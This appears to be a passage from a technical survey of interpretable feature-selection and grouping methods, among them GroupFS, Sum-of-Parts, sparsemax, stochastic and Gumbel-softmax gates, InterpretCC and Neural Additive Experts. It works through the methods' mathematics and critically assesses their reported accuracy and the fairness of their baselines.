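So far, the designer has supplied the groups. GroupFS, the method in *Unsupervised Feature Selection Through Group Discovery*, learns them from data without labels. It gives each feature a share in each of C possible groups, and during training these shares move toward a single group per feature. Each group has a gate, and a feature's weight is the average of the gates, weighted by its shares. The shares and gates are the same for every input. Training minimizes a loss with three parts:

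$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_s + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_f + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$$

The first part, 𝓛_s, is low when each kept feature has similar values in samples that are similar across the kept features as a whole. GroupFS recomputes these similarities as the gates change, so that noisy features stop influencing which samples count as neighbours. The second part, 𝓛_f, favours placing similar features in the same group and penalizes groups that duplicate one another. The third is the penalty on large groups with open gates.

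The GroupFS paper tested the selected features by running a standard clustering algorithm on them alone and measuring how well it recovered the known classes. GroupFS came first or tied for first on six of nine datasets. On noisy images of the digits 3 and 8, clustering accuracy was 83.3% with the 51 pixels GroupFS selected, compared with 72.6% with all 784. On the Yale face images, accuracy was higher with all the pixels (46.6%) than with the GroupFS selection (42.1%). The comparison somewhat favoured GroupFS, because the paper used clustering accuracy, which requires labels, to choose how many of its groups to keep, and then gave the other methods the same number of features.

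Some of the groups are easy to name. In data on school students, the top group contained daily and weekly alcohol consumption, and another contained the parents' education and the mother's job. But GroupFS groups similar features, which are not necessarily the ones that interact. It never uses the outcome, so nothing in its loss would group two unrelated measurements whose product affects the outcome. It also makes no predictions, so its gates cannot show what a later model does with the selected features.

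In *Nonparametric Regression via Tree-Guided Feature Aggregation*, Manage, Wang and Wells (2026) start from a known tree of features and learn how finely to divide it. Each node of the tree becomes a variable equal to the sum of the features below it. In one of their examples, purchases at McDonald's could enter a model separately or as part of total spending on fast food, restaurants or food.

Their method, KR-TEXAS, predicts an outcome by averaging the outcomes of similar cases. Each node has a weight that sets how much differences in its total count against similarity, and a penalty pushes many of these weights to zero. The method aims to keep a node if three conditions hold:

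- Every feature below the node affects the outcome.
- A small change in any of these features has the same effect as an equal change in any other.
- At least one feature under a neighbouring branch has a different effect, so moving further up the tree would lose information.

The method first estimates each feature's effect, then uses those estimates to penalize nodes more heavily if they seem to fail a condition. Manage and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the probability of selecting exactly the intended nodes approaches one as the dataset grows.

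A feature with a weight of zero can still affect the prediction through its group's total. If the model keeps total fast-food spending and gives McDonald's a weight of zero, an extra purchase at McDonald's still changes the prediction. The zero means only that the model does not distinguish McDonald's from the other fast-food chains. The features in such a group enter as a single sum, so the prediction cannot depend on the ratio between them.

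### Limits of one set of groups

A dropped group may still contain useful information. Suppose laboratories A and B run the same blood tests and get identical results. Dividing a coefficient vector v between them in any proportion, including giving all of it to A, leaves the group lasso's fit and penalty unchanged. With real data, a little noise can decide which laboratory stays in the model. If B is dropped, the model does not use B's results for any patient, even though they predict the outcome.

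Xu and colleagues found signs of this instability in two standard datasets with strongly correlated features. When they ranked the ten features in a diabetes dataset by their effects at average values, one blood measurement came third under the lasso and last under NIMO, although the two models had similar accuracy. Xu and colleagues suggest that the models may be selecting different features from the same correlated set.

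The boundaries of the groups also affect which features the model keeps. With λ = 2 in the group lasso, a feature whose entry in S_j is 5 faces a threshold of 2 if it is in a group of its own, and the model keeps it with a coefficient of 3. If it shares a group with nine useless features, the threshold rises to 2√10, or about 6.3, and the model sets the whole group to zero. Huang and Zhang (2009) proved in *The Benefit of Group Sparsity* that the group lasso outperforms the lasso when the useful features are concentrated in a few groups, but the advantage depends on how well the grouping fits the data.

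A single set of groups is also awkward when the relevant evidence differs between inputs. In Ellinson and colleagues' café example, hot chocolate matters on cold days and iced drinks matter on warm ones, so a fixed selection has to include both, along with temperature. An additive model can still handle this with a term for temperature and hot chocolate that goes to zero on warm days. The display then shows temperature in the group whose contribution it controls.

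A designer can write out the necessary terms by hand for a café dataset with five columns. But an image divided into a 14-by-14 grid has 196 patches, which form 19,110 pairs and more than 1.2 million sets of three, too many to write out.

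## Groups chosen for each input in the Sum-of-Parts model

There are more than 10⁴¹ ways to pick 39 patches, about a fifth of the total, from an image of 196. The Sum-of-Parts model uses a neural network that reads each input and proposes up to 20 groups for it. You and colleagues built the model as a wrapper around an existing classifier, which they call the backbone. In their notation, the weighted sum becomes

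$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} c_i\, h(g_i \odot x)$$

Here h is the backbone, g_i is the mask for group i, ⊙ is elementwise multiplication, and c_i is the group's weight. Both masks and weights depend on the input.

They tried the wrapper on three tasks. For ImageNet-S, a set of labelled photographs, the backbone was a Vision Transformer, which cuts an image into patches and uses attention to mix information between them. For CosmoGrid, a set of simulated maps of matter in the universe, the backbone was a convolutional network that estimates two physical constants from each map. For MultiRC, where the task is to judge whether an answer to a question about a passage is correct, the backbone was the language model BERT, and the features were word pieces.

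### From one image to twenty predictions

The group generator, which proposes the groups, begins with a copy of the backbone up to its second-to-last layer. This copy turns each patch into a vector. In a Vision Transformer, each patch's vector already includes information from the rest of the image.

A self-attention step then compares one patch, the query, with every patch in the image and gives each a share of attention. The generator forms one group by keeping the 20% of patches with the largest shares and masking the rest.

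Each of the 196 patches can serve as the query, which gives 196 candidate groups. Weiqiu You and colleagues use 20 of them, from queries spaced evenly across the image. They found that groups from the same attention head (one set of learned comparisons) tend to be similar. They use four heads for the cosmological maps and one for photographs and text. For photographs and text, they also apply a blur that makes neighbouring features more likely to enter a group together, which partly explains why the displayed regions look neat.

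The backbone then makes a separate prediction from each masked image. For a photograph, it receives about 39 real patches and zeros in place of the other 157. The masking happens before the backbone mixes any patches, so it cannot use the content of patches outside a group when making that group's prediction. Which patches are in the group can still depend on the whole image.

Finally, the group selector assigns the weights. Each class has its own query vector, which the selector compares with the backbone's last hidden layer for each masked image, so a group can matter for one class and not for another. In an example from *Sum-of-Parts Models*, one group from a photograph of a fish leaves out the fish. This group contributes 1% to the prediction "tench" and 21% to "rooster".

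The selector never receives the unmasked image, so a patch that belongs to no group can affect the output only by changing which patches the generator picks. This partly prevents the problem that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola warned about, where weights computed from the entire input can determine the prediction by themselves.

### Sparsemax

The selector's comparison gives each group a raw score, and sparsemax turns the scores into weights. Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, introduced it as an alternative to softmax, the usual way to turn scores into shares. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so every item gets a positive share, however small. Sparsemax instead returns the point closest to the list of scores among all lists of non-negative numbers that sum to one:

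$$\text{sparsemax}(z) = \underset{p \ge 0,\; \sum_i p_i = 1}{\arg\min}\; \|p - z\|^2$$

The solution has a simple form. Subtract the same threshold τ from every score, and replace any negative result with zero:

$$p_i = \max(0,\; z_i - \tau)$$

The threshold τ must make the weights sum to one. To compute it, the model sorts the scores from largest to smallest and finds the largest k for which 1 plus k times the k-th score exceeds the sum of the first k scores. Then τ is that sum minus 1, divided by k.

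Suppose three groups have scores of 1.2, 0.9 and 0.1. The test passes for k = 2 because 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 2.8 is greater than 1.2 + 0.9 = 2.1. It fails for k = 3 because 1 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.3 is less than 1.2 + 0.9 + 0.1 = 2.2. The largest k that passes is therefore 2, and τ = (2.1 − 1)/2 = 0.55. The weights are 0.65, 0.35 and 0.

If the backbone's predictions from the three groups are 2, −1 and 4, the output is

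$$0.65 \times 2 + 0.35 \times (-1) + 0 \times 4 = 0.95$$

The first group contributes 1.3, the second −0.35 and the third nothing. With softmax, the weights would be about 0.48, 0.36 and 0.16, and the output would be 1.25. More than half of that would come from the third group, which has the lowest score but the highest prediction.

The third group's score could rise from 0.1 to 0.55 without changing the output, because its weight stays at zero until its score passes the threshold. Under softmax, changing any one score changes all three weights.

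How many groups survive depends on the scale of the scores. You and colleagues multiply them by a constant β before applying sparsemax. The table shows the effect on the same three groups:

| β | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.57, 0.42, 0.02 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.65, 0.35, 0 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.80, 0.20, 0 | 1.40 |
| 4 | 1, 0, 0 | 2.00 |

When the highest score exceeds the next highest by at least 1, the group with that score receives all the weight. A display with only one group may therefore be due to a large β as much as to anything about the image.

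The selector's queries start as the backbone's weights for each class, and its other parameters initially leave the vectors unchanged. Before training, the selector therefore scores groups by almost the same multiplication that the backbone uses to predict a class, so the groups that most favour a class get the largest weights for it. The example above, in which the group with the highest prediction gets no weight, could arise only after training had changed the selector.

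### Training around a hard mask

You et al. train the selector and the generator, including the generator's copy of the backbone's layers, but keep the backbone that makes the predictions frozen. Training uses only the correct answer for each input, with no labels for which patches belong together.

The masks contain only zeros and ones because later layers could amplify a patch multiplied by 0.01, just as they can amplify a small first-layer weight. The group's prediction might then depend on a patch that is shown as absent in the display. The first version of the model allowed fractional masks. It used sparsemax both to choose the patches and to weight the groups, and about 60% of the patches in a typical group had nonzero entries.

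A hard mask makes the generator difficult to train. Training measures how the error would respond to a tiny change in each parameter, but a tiny change in attention almost never changes which patches are in the top 20%. When the mask stays the same, the measured response is zero, so the generator learns nothing.

Their solution is to multiply each group's prediction by a scale λ_i during training:

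$$\lambda_i = \sum_{j \in \text{group } i} a_{ij} \;-\; \sum_{j \notin \text{group } i} a_{ij}$$

Here a_ij is the share of attention that query i gives to patch j. The scale is the total share given to the selected patches minus the total share given to the rest, so it lies between −1 and 1 and responds to small changes in attention.

Suppose an image has ten patches and the generator keeps two, with shares of 0.30 and 0.25. A third patch has 0.20, and the other seven have 0.25 between them. Then λ = 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10. If the group's prediction favours the correct class, a larger λ reduces the training error, so training shifts attention toward the two selected patches. If the prediction counts against the correct class, training shifts attention toward the other eight. Among those eight, the third patch gets the strongest push, because the push on each patch's underlying score is proportional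 to the patch's current share. When the third patch's share passes that of a selected patch, it replaces that patch in the group.

This signal can show that a group was unhelpful, but not which of the missing patches would have been better. The generator has to learn that from many images, since the same parameters produce the groups for all of them. If attention were spread evenly over 196 patches at the start of training, the selected fifth would hold 0.2 of the total, and λ would be 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. The training loss would then count each prediction with its sign reversed until attention became more concentrated.

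Martins and Astudillo show that the output of sparsemax does not change when scores below its threshold change slightly. A group with zero weight therefore has no effect on the parameters when the model trains on that input, even if the group's prediction was excellent.

For regression tasks such as CosmoGrid, the scale multiplies the negative of the error instead of the prediction, because scaling a predicted quantity would make it wrong.

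The paper is inconsistent about whether the scale is also part of the finished model. The main text and the algorithm leave it out of the prediction, but a formula in the appendix includes it. If the prediction does include the scale, users need to see it to calculate the output correctly. With scales of 0.9 and 0.5, the first two groups in the sparsemax example would contribute 1.17 and −0.175, for an output of 0.995. A user who saw only the weights and the group predictions would calculate 0.95.

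Training takes little compute because the backbone is frozen and the masks block the training signal, so nothing has to pass back through the twenty predictions. One run on ImageNet takes about a day. But the backbone learned its task from complete inputs and now has to make predictions from a fifth of one. Madsen and colleagues object to post-hoc methods because a network's output on inputs with missing features may be mere extrapolation, and that objection applies here too. You and colleagues reply that Vision Transformers mostly keep their predictions when parts of an image are blacked out, because their training used varied distortions, and that blank regions are less unnatural in a map of matter than in a photograph. This gives some reassurance about small gaps, but each group here removes four-fifths of the image.

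### How much accuracy the groups cost

The table gives the error rate on the two classification tasks and the mean squared error on CosmoGrid. The "conversions" are post-hoc methods that You and colleagues turned into predictors for comparison.

| Model | What it sums over | ImageNet-S | CosmoGrid | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone alone | the whole input | 0.097 | 0.009 | 0.318 |
| Sum-of-Parts | up to 20 groups | 0.267 | 0.025 | 0.366 |
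| SHAP conversion | 1 group | 0.306 | 0.028 | 0.455 |
| LIME conversion | 1 group | 0.327 | 0.049 | 0.475 |
| RISE conversion | 1 group | 0.732 | 0.036 | 0.366 |
| FRESH, modified | 1 group | 0.537 | – | 0.386 |
| BagNet | fixed patches | 0.501 | – | – |

Sum-of-Parts has the lowest error of the self-attributing models on both vision tasks. On MultiRC, it ties for the lowest with the self-attributing version of RISE, a method that scores features by testing the model on randomly masked inputs.

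Sum-of-Parts is still much less accurate than the backbone network inside it. It misclassifies about 267 photographs in a thousand, while the backbone alone misclassifies about 97. On CosmoGrid the squared error nearly triples, so the typical error grows by about two-thirds. The drop in accuracy on MultiRC is smaller, at 4.8 percentage points. The paper's first figure describes the design as one that "maintains performance", which is hard to accept for photographs. A hospital or bank that already had the backbone would give up 17 percentage points of image accuracy to see the groups.

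The first version of the paper reported a far smaller loss of accuracy, with the model at 88.8%, the backbone at 91.6% and FRESH at 85.6%. But that test covered only the first ten ImageNet classes, while the later one used a photograph from each of 919 classes. The later version also used binary masks and smaller groups, with 20% of the patches instead of about 60%. Because all of this changed together, we can't tell from the two versions which change widened the gap.

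The weights sum to one, so if every mask kept every patch, the model would output the backbone's ordinary prediction and match its accuracy. The 17-point drop therefore comes from hiding patches from a network that has not learned to predict without them. Retraining the backbone on masked images might recover some of this accuracy, but it would produce a second model that no longer matches the one the user started with.

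### Whether the baselines had a fair chance

SHAP and LIME score features but don't make predictions. To compare them with Sum-of-Parts, You and colleagues followed the procedure from FRESH. They kept the 20% of features with the highest scores, masked the rest and passed the result to the same frozen backbone. They used the backbone's output for this single group as the prediction.

A typical conversion predicts once from a fifth of the image, while Sum-of-Parts predicts from up to twenty different fifths and combines the results. Five groups that did not overlap could cover almost every patch. Groups from one attention head do overlap, so the real coverage is probably a good deal lower, but it can easily be more than a fifth. Sum-of-Parts also learned to choose groups that work well with the masked backbone, whereas LIME and SHAP were not trained for this purpose or designed to supply the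 input for a second prediction.

An ablation in the same paper helps to separate the effect of using several groups from the effect of choosing them well. You and colleagues varied the number of groups on ImageNet-S and found that accuracy improved up to five groups and then levelled off. The error with two groups was 6 percentage points higher than with five, so it must be roughly 0.33 if five groups do about as well as twenty. The SHAP conversion had an error of 0.306 with just one group. On this evidence, Sum-of-Parts does better than SHAP because it adds up several groups, with no sign that its individual groups are better. Even with twenty groups, its advantage is modest relative to the uncertainty, with an error of 0.267 ± 0.017 compared with 0.306 ± 0.027 for SHAP.

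A more informative comparison would also give SHAP several groups, for instance by splitting its highest-scoring patches into five sets and averaging the backbone's predictions on them.

Sum-of-Parts runs the backbone 20 times per input, and You and colleagues allowed LIME, SHAP and RISE the same number of runs. But these methods learn about the features only from those runs, while Sum-of-Parts also uses what it learned in training on other images. Twenty perturbed images are far too few for LIME to estimate 196 coefficients, one for each patch. The small number of runs may explain why RISE, which depends on averaging over many random masks, failed on 73% of the photographs.

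Like the Sum-of-Parts model, learned versions of SHAP have a training phase. You et al. tested three of them on ImageNet-S, and their errors ranged from 0.71 to 0.83, much higher than ordinary SHAP's under the same conversion.

The conversions do have an advantage in that they explain the class the backbone predicted from the complete image, so a more accurate model has already influenced which patches they keep. You et al. separately tested whether masks can reveal the answer.

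FRESH had a different disadvantage. In its original form, it trains a second network to make predictions from the selected words alone, but You et al. left that step out so that all the methods would use the same frozen backbone. The score of 0.537 therefore comes from a Vision Transformer masked according to its own attention, and shows little about how FRESH would perform with a predictor trained on the selected inputs. On MultiRC, the kind of task FRESH was designed for, even this reduced version came within 2 percentage points of Sum-of-Parts, well inside the margin of error.

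BagNet differs in its network as well as its groups. It has its own convolutional architecture, and You and colleagues used an existing trained copy. Its error of 0.501 reflects both the fixed patches and the different network, and the comparison cannot separate their effects.

### Fewer groups, smaller groups and the running cost

The levelling-off at five groups suggests a way to save computation. Each group needs its own run of the backbone, so a model with five groups needs a quarter as many runs as one with twenty. You et al. estimate that this would make the model about four times as efficient with comparable accuracy. The generator adds most of another run, because its copy of the backbone has to process the full image first, so the gain is closer to three and a half times. Each prediction still takes several times as much computation as the backbone alone, but the runs are independent,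 so a machine with enough memory can do them in parallel.

Five groups may not be the right number for a photograph. All the ImageNet groups come from one attention head, and You et al. observed that such groups resemble one another. The sixth and later groups may add little because they nearly duplicate the first five. If the generator produced more varied groups, adding more than five might still help.

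The first version made more groups, one from each query in each of two heads. A photograph of 196 patches therefore had 392 groups, and the backbone ran separately on each.

A user can also change the group size after training, which helps because nobody knows in advance how small a group must be for a radiologist or loan officer to understand it. The attention shares rank all the patches, so keeping 10% instead of 20% only requires moving the cut-off. On ImageNet-S, the error of Sum-of-Parts rose more slowly than that of the other self-attributing models as the groups shrank below the 20% used in training. On CosmoGrid, it had the lowest average error across group sizes. On MultiRC, FRESH did slightly better at the group sizes that Sum-of-Parts had not been trained on.

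### A cheaper design that weights patches after mixing

Sum-of-Parts needs the twenty runs because it masks the image before the backbone mixes its patches. *SAP-ViT* (Zhang, Nejdl and Tang, 2026) presents a classifier for medical images that runs the Vision Transformer only once, on the complete image, and credits single patches instead of groups. The paper cites Sum-of-Parts as a foundation for models whose predictions can be split into visible terms.

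The transformer's last layer gives one vector e_i for each patch. A small network scores these vectors, softmax turns the scores into weights α_i, and the prediction for class c is

$$\ell_c = b_c + \sum_{i} \alpha_i\, W_c^\top e_i$$

where W_c holds the learned weights for the class and b_c is a constant. Each patch's term adds to the total exactly. Softmax never gives a weight of zero, so Zhang and colleagues add a penalty on the entropy of the weights, which is 5.28 when 196 patches share the weight equally and falls to zero when one patch has it all. The penalty concentrates the weight on fewer patches but does not remove the others.

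By the last layer, however, self-attention has passed information between all the patches, so SAP-ViT's term for a patch in the lower left of a chest X-ray may depend on a shadow in the upper right. A Sum-of-Parts contribution, in contrast, comes from a prediction made using only the pixels in its group. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of SAP-ViT and add a second model to estimate which input patches supplied the information in each influential vector.

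That model uses a patch's vectors from before and after the transformer to estimate the "context" that the patch picked up from elsewhere, then finds the input patches that most resemble this context. To make the comparison possible, training pushes the estimated context to point in the same direction as the patch's own input vector. This seems to work against the aim of capturing what came from other patches. Zhang and colleagues report that the alignment step improves the explanations in their tests, but they call the resulting map approximate and do not claim that it recovers each patch's true causal contribution. They train this second model after freezing the classifier, and its output plays no part in the prediction, so the map back to the image is a post-hoc explanation, even though the sum over patches is built into SAP-ViT.

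## Feature gates and routing to groups

Sum-of-Parts is expensive to run because it makes a separate prediction from each group. A model that makes a single selection needs only one prediction. In a feature-gating model, a selector outputs a gate for every feature, and one predictor reads everything that passes:

$$f(x) = h(z(x) \odot x)$$

Here z(x) is the list of gates and h is the predictor. This model is the weighted sum with one group and a weight of one. If the selector passes an applicant's income, debt and missed payments, the display lists those three features beside the prediction. It does not show how much each one contributed, because the predictor can combine them in any way.

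Yes-or-no gates, like the hard masks in Sum-of-Parts, provide no training signal. Most gating models solve this by adding random noise to the gates during training.

### Making a yes-or-no choice trainable

*Feature selection using Stochastic Gates* (2018) defines the gate for feature d as

$$z_d = \max(0, \min(1, \mu_d + \varepsilon_d))$$

Training adjusts μ_d, and ε_d is a fresh draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and fixed standard deviation σ. Each μ_d starts at 0.5. If σ is also 0.5, the gate is fully closed on 16% of draws, fully open on another 16%, and partly open on the rest. When the gate is partly open, it moves one for one with μ_d, so training can measure whether opening it further would reduce the error.

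The noise also lets closed gates reopen during training. Without noise, a gate with μ_d = −0.2 would be exactly zero, and a tiny change in μ_d would not open it. With noise, the gate still opens on about a third of the draws, so training can restore a feature that it dropped early.

To keep most gates shut, training adds a penalty on the expected number of open gates:

$$\lambda \sum_{d} P(z_d > 0) = \lambda \sum_{d} \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_d}{\sigma}\right)$$

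where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below t. With σ = 0.5, a gate adds 0.84 to the sum when μ_d is 0.5, 0.98 when it is 1, and 0.999 when it is 1.5. The penalty barely grows once a gate is open, so it avoids the shrinkage that the lasso and group lasso impose on the features they keep. After training, the noise goes and the gate is simply μ_d, cut off at 0 and 1. In the paper's simulations the gates settled at 0 or 1. When the signal is weak, training for that long can overfit, and the paper suggests stopping early and using a cutoff such as 0.5.

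These gates are the same for every input. Some recent models still use them this way, including *GRAFT* (2026), a survival model in which every patient in a training batch gets the same mask. *Contextual Feature Selection with Conditional Stochastic Gates* (2023) instead uses a second network to set each μ_d from context variables.

The main alternative is the Gumbel-softmax, which Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, introduced for any choice among categories. For a single gate, the selector outputs a score a, the log-odds that the gate is open. Training adds the difference between two random draws, g₁ and g₂, each computed as −log(−log u) from a uniform random number u. Opening the gate whenever the total is above zero would give exactly the intended probability, but that is another step with no useful slope. The Gumbel-softmax replaces the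 step with a smooth curve:

$$y = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + g_1 - g_2)/T}}$$

Suppose a gate should be open 70% of the time, so a is about 0.85, and the noise is −0.5. The gate's value is 0.97 at a temperature T of 0.1, 0.59 at 1, and 0.51 at 10. Low temperatures give gates close to 0 or 1 but an erratic training signal, while high temperatures give a steadier signal but leave every gate half open. Jang and colleagues usually start with a high temperature and lower it during training. They also describe a "straight-through" version, which rounds y to 0 or 1 when computing the prediction but uses the unrounded y when computing the training signal.

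*Feature selection using Stochastic Gates* raises two objections to selecting features with this family of methods. The plain Gumbel-softmax never reaches zero, so it ranks features without removing any. A clipped variant, hard concrete, does reach zero, but its noise produces extreme values more often, and repeated training runs select quite different features. The first objection does not apply to a model that rounds its gates or cuts them off at a threshold.

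### Gates that change with the input

*Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) used the Gumbel-softmax to explain a finished model. In its method, L2X, a selector scores the features of each input, and k random draws pick up to k of them. A second network learns to reproduce the finished model's output from those features alone. The user sees the k highest-scoring features. L2X is post-hoc, since the finished model still predicts from the full input.

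In L2X the user has to fix k, the number of selected features, in advance. *INVASE*, by Yoon, Jordon and Schaar, lets that number vary from one input to the next. It trains the selector by reinforcement learning, with a third network as the baseline for judging each selection. Both methods train the selector together with the network that predicts from its selections, and Jethani and colleagues found selection leakage in this arrangement.

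*Locally Sparse Neural Networks for Tabular Biomedical Data* (Yang, Lindenbaum and Kluger, 2021) introduces LSPIN, which sets stochastic gates separately for each input. A gating network takes the input and outputs the μ values for all the gates, and a predictor trained alongside it takes the gated input. The loss penalizes open gates and also penalizes differences between the gates of similar inputs.

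The motivating example has ten samples from two hidden populations. The outcome is −2x₁ + x₂ − 0.5x₃ in one population and −0.5x₃ + x₄ − 2x₅ in the other. Several strong standard models failed to learn the pattern from so little data, but LSPIN learned it and picked out the right features for each sample. Yang and colleagues also ran five larger simulations and scored how well each method found the relevant features, with 1 being perfect. LSPIN scored between 0.86 and 1, while L2X never exceeded 0.80 and INVASE never exceeded 0.70.

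Gating helped most on real data with many features and few samples. On one dataset with 5,748 features and 136 training samples, a version of LSPIN with a linear predictor reached 92.6% accuracy using a median of six features per sample. The lasso reached 87.7% with 49 features, and an ordinary network reached 62.6% with all 5,748. Each test set had only 35 samples, so one sample changes the accuracy on that set by almost three percentage points.

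On handwritten digits, LSPIN reached 98.5% accuracy from a median of seven pixels out of 784, and the linear version reached 98.3%. A linear predictor can only add up pixel values multiplied by fixed coefficients, so anything more complicated in the decision has to come from the gating network, which takes the whole image as input. Although the predictor received only the selected pixels, choosing them was probably a large part of recognizing the digit.

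### InterpretCC: gating features or whole groups

In *Intrinsic User-Centric Interpretability Through Global Mixture of Experts*, Swamy, Montariol and colleagues (2025) present two designs under the name InterpretCC. The simpler one, Feature Gating, has the structure described above. A selector, which they call the discriminator network, scores every feature. A Gumbel-softmax gate passes the features that score above a threshold, and one predictor makes the prediction from the masked input.

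The second design, Group Routing, gates whole groups:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i(x)\, f_i(x_{G_i})$$

People assign each feature to exactly one of K groups before training, and the groups stay the same for the whole dataset. Each group has its own expert network f_i, which receives only that group's features. The discriminator takes the full input and sets a weight w_i(x) for each group. The model skips any group whose weight is zero, so the groups it uses can vary from input to input.

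During training, Swamy and colleagues use soft masks, which keep every weight above zero so that all the experts can learn from every example. After training, they switch to hard masks, which set low weights to exactly zero. They recommend a temperature of about 10 and a threshold of 0.7 to 0.8. At that temperature, if we ignore the noise, a feature with a score of zero enters training at half strength, but it would need a score of about 8.5 to pass a threshold of 0.7. The predictor may therefore learn to use features that the hard masks later remove. An appendix describes a different setup, with a temperature of 1 and rounded gates during training, and it is unclear which setup produced which result.

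### Accuracy on courses, text and tumours

Swamy and colleagues tested both designs on eight classification tasks. For each of four online courses, the models used data from the first 40% of the weeks to predict whether a student would pass. The other four tasks were sorting news articles by topic, judging the sentiment of film reviews, classifying breast tumours as malignant or benign, and classifying synthetic data. The scores below are percentages, and those for the courses are balanced accuracy, which gives passing and failing students equal weight as groups.

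| Task | Ordinary network | Neural additive model | Feature Gating | Group Routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal processing course | 82.8 | 85.2 | 90.8 | 84.9 |
| Geomatics course | 73.0 | 65.1 | 71.9 | 81.6 |
| Water treatment course | 73.9 | 73.1 | 82.9 | 78.3 |
| African cities course | 74.9 | 71.4 | 77.8 | 72.1 |
| News topics | 89.9 | – | 85.7 | 90.4 |
| Film reviews | 91.1 | – | 88.2 | 91.8 |
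| Breast cancer | 89.7 | 88.8 | 78.2 | 94.9 |
| Synthetic data | 86.7 | 87.9 | 89.5 | 89.5 |

Feature Gating did worst on breast cancer, where it scored 11.5 percentage points below the ordinary network. It also scored about four points lower on news and three points lower on film reviews, but scores varied enough between runs that these gaps may be due to chance. Group Routing beat the ordinary network on seven of the eight tasks, but only the gains on geomatics and breast cancer were statistically significant. Its course results are somewhat inflated because the table uses the best of three groupings for each course.

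Some of the Feature Gating results are less certain than they look. The reported spread for the geomatics course is 0.01 across three training runs, but with about 45 students in the test set, one changed prediction would move the score by at least two points. The spreads for the courses are therefore probably fractions, and 0.01 means one percentage point. If so, the water treatment score has a spread of four points, and the gain there is much less certain. The synthetic result is also in doubt, because an appendix lists 84.7% for Feature Gating and attributes the 89.5% to a competing model.

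Feature Gating used about 10% of the 45 features for a typical student, 39.7% of the 30 breast cancer features (about twelve), and 59.8% of the words in a film review, or about four of an average seven. It used a small share of the words in news articles, which average 35 words. It lost the most accuracy on breast cancer, which Swamy and colleagues take as a sign that the task needs more features.

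### Groupings from papers, theory and GPT-4

Group Routing requires someone to divide the features into groups. For text, Swamy and colleagues used the ten main classes of the Dewey Decimal system, which libraries use to shelve books by subject, as groups. A language model assigned each word to the nearest class. For example, it assigned "school" to the social sciences.

For breast cancer, they describe the 30 features as ten measurements of each of three cell nuclei and give each nucleus an expert. But according to the dataset's documentation, the columns are the mean, standard error and largest values of ten measurements over all the nuclei in an image, so the three groups labelled as cells are probably these three summaries. The model still predicts well with this grouping, but a doctor who read "Cell 3" on the display would be misled.

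The courses allowed a direct comparison of three ways to group the features. The first grouped features by the research paper that proposed them. The second followed learning theory, with groups such as effort, regularity and proactivity. The third came from GPT-4, which was given descriptions of the features and asked to group them as a learning scientist would.

| Course | Ordinary network | By research paper | By learning theory | By GPT-4 |
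|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal processing | 82.8 | 82.4 | 82.3 | 84.9 |
| Geomatics | 73.0 | 69.6 | 81.6 | 81.2 |
| Water treatment | 73.9 | 78.3 | 72.3 | 75.1 |
| African cities | 74.9 | 69.9 | 72.1 | 71.0 |
| Average | 76.2 | 75.1 | 77.1 | 78.0 |

The averages are calculated from the rows above them; those printed in the paper are half a point higher for every column except GPT-4's. The differences between the averages are small compared with the spread between runs, which reached 7.6 points for GPT-4's grouping on signal processing. GPT-4's grouping seems to have done about as well as the one based on theory, and no grouping was best on every course.

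A short list of groups can cover many features. GPT-4's "interaction patterns" group contains 22 of the 45 features, and its "assessment behavior" group contains two. If a display lists only "interaction patterns", the model may have used nearly half the features.

Swamy and colleagues also asked 56 teachers to rate the explanations. They want users to be able to conclude that "the model did not use any other aspects to make this prediction". As in the earlier loan example, that conclusion holds for the predictor or the active experts but not for the whole model, because the discriminator reads every feature. Swamy and colleagues leave the discriminator opaque on purpose. They argue that teachers can act on which features a prediction used but not on why the network selected them. They note that decision trees could replace the discriminator and give readable rules for each selection, but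 the explanations would be longer and the model might be less accurate.

### Neural additive experts: gating without dropping features

Feature gating removes features and lets the rest interact out of sight. Xiong, Sinha and Zhang (2026), in *Neural Additive Experts*, keep every feature and use gates to adjust how much each one adds. Their model starts from a neural additive model but gives each feature several small expert networks instead of one:

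$$f(x) = \omega_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{d} \sum_{k=1}^{K} r_{ik}(x)\, g_{ik}(x_i)$$

Each expert g_ik takes only feature i as input. For each feature, the experts' weights r_ik(x) sum to one and depend on all the features. For example, longitude could have one expert for the coast and another for inland districts, with weights that depend partly on latitude.

A construction in the paper shows how this captures interactions. A model can compute x₁·x₂ for features between −1 and 1 by giving the first feature two experts, 2x₁ and −2x₁. When x₂ = 1, the gate sets the weights to 0.75 and 0.25, and the output is 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₁ = x₁. When x₂ = 0, the weights are equal and the output is zero. The model's output is exact, but all the credit goes to the first feature, as in the earlier per-feature model of this product.

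The display gives some warning of this by showing, for each value of a feature, the lowest and highest outputs of that feature's experts. The feature's contribution always lies within this range. At x₁ = 1, the range runs from −2 to 2, so a user can see that other features matter a great deal, though not which ones. On California house prices, the range for longitude was wide between −120 and −119 degrees. A separate plot of longitude against latitude showed that coastal districts there had higher predicted prices.

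Xiong and colleagues consider it an advantage that the main explanation needs only one plot per feature. The eight housing features need eight plots, compared with 36 for an additive model with a term for every pair. But finding out which feature moved a contribution within its range requires going back to the 28 pairs.

A penalty on disagreement between a feature's experts controls how wide the ranges are. In the table, additivity is the share of the variation in a feature's contribution that its own value explains, averaged over the features. Error is the root-mean-square error on the housing data.

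| Penalty strength | Additivity | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.522 | 0.451 |
| 0.1 | 0.562 | 0.451 |
| 1 | 0.639 | 0.458 |
| 10 | 0.897 | 0.515 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.582 |

An ordinary neural additive model had an error of 0.572 on the same data, and boosted trees had 0.443. So the experts recover almost all the accuracy lost by leaving out interactions. But at the default strength of 0.1, other features account for more than 40% of the variation in a typical contribution. On card fraud, the gain in AUC was negligible, from 0.977 to 0.982.

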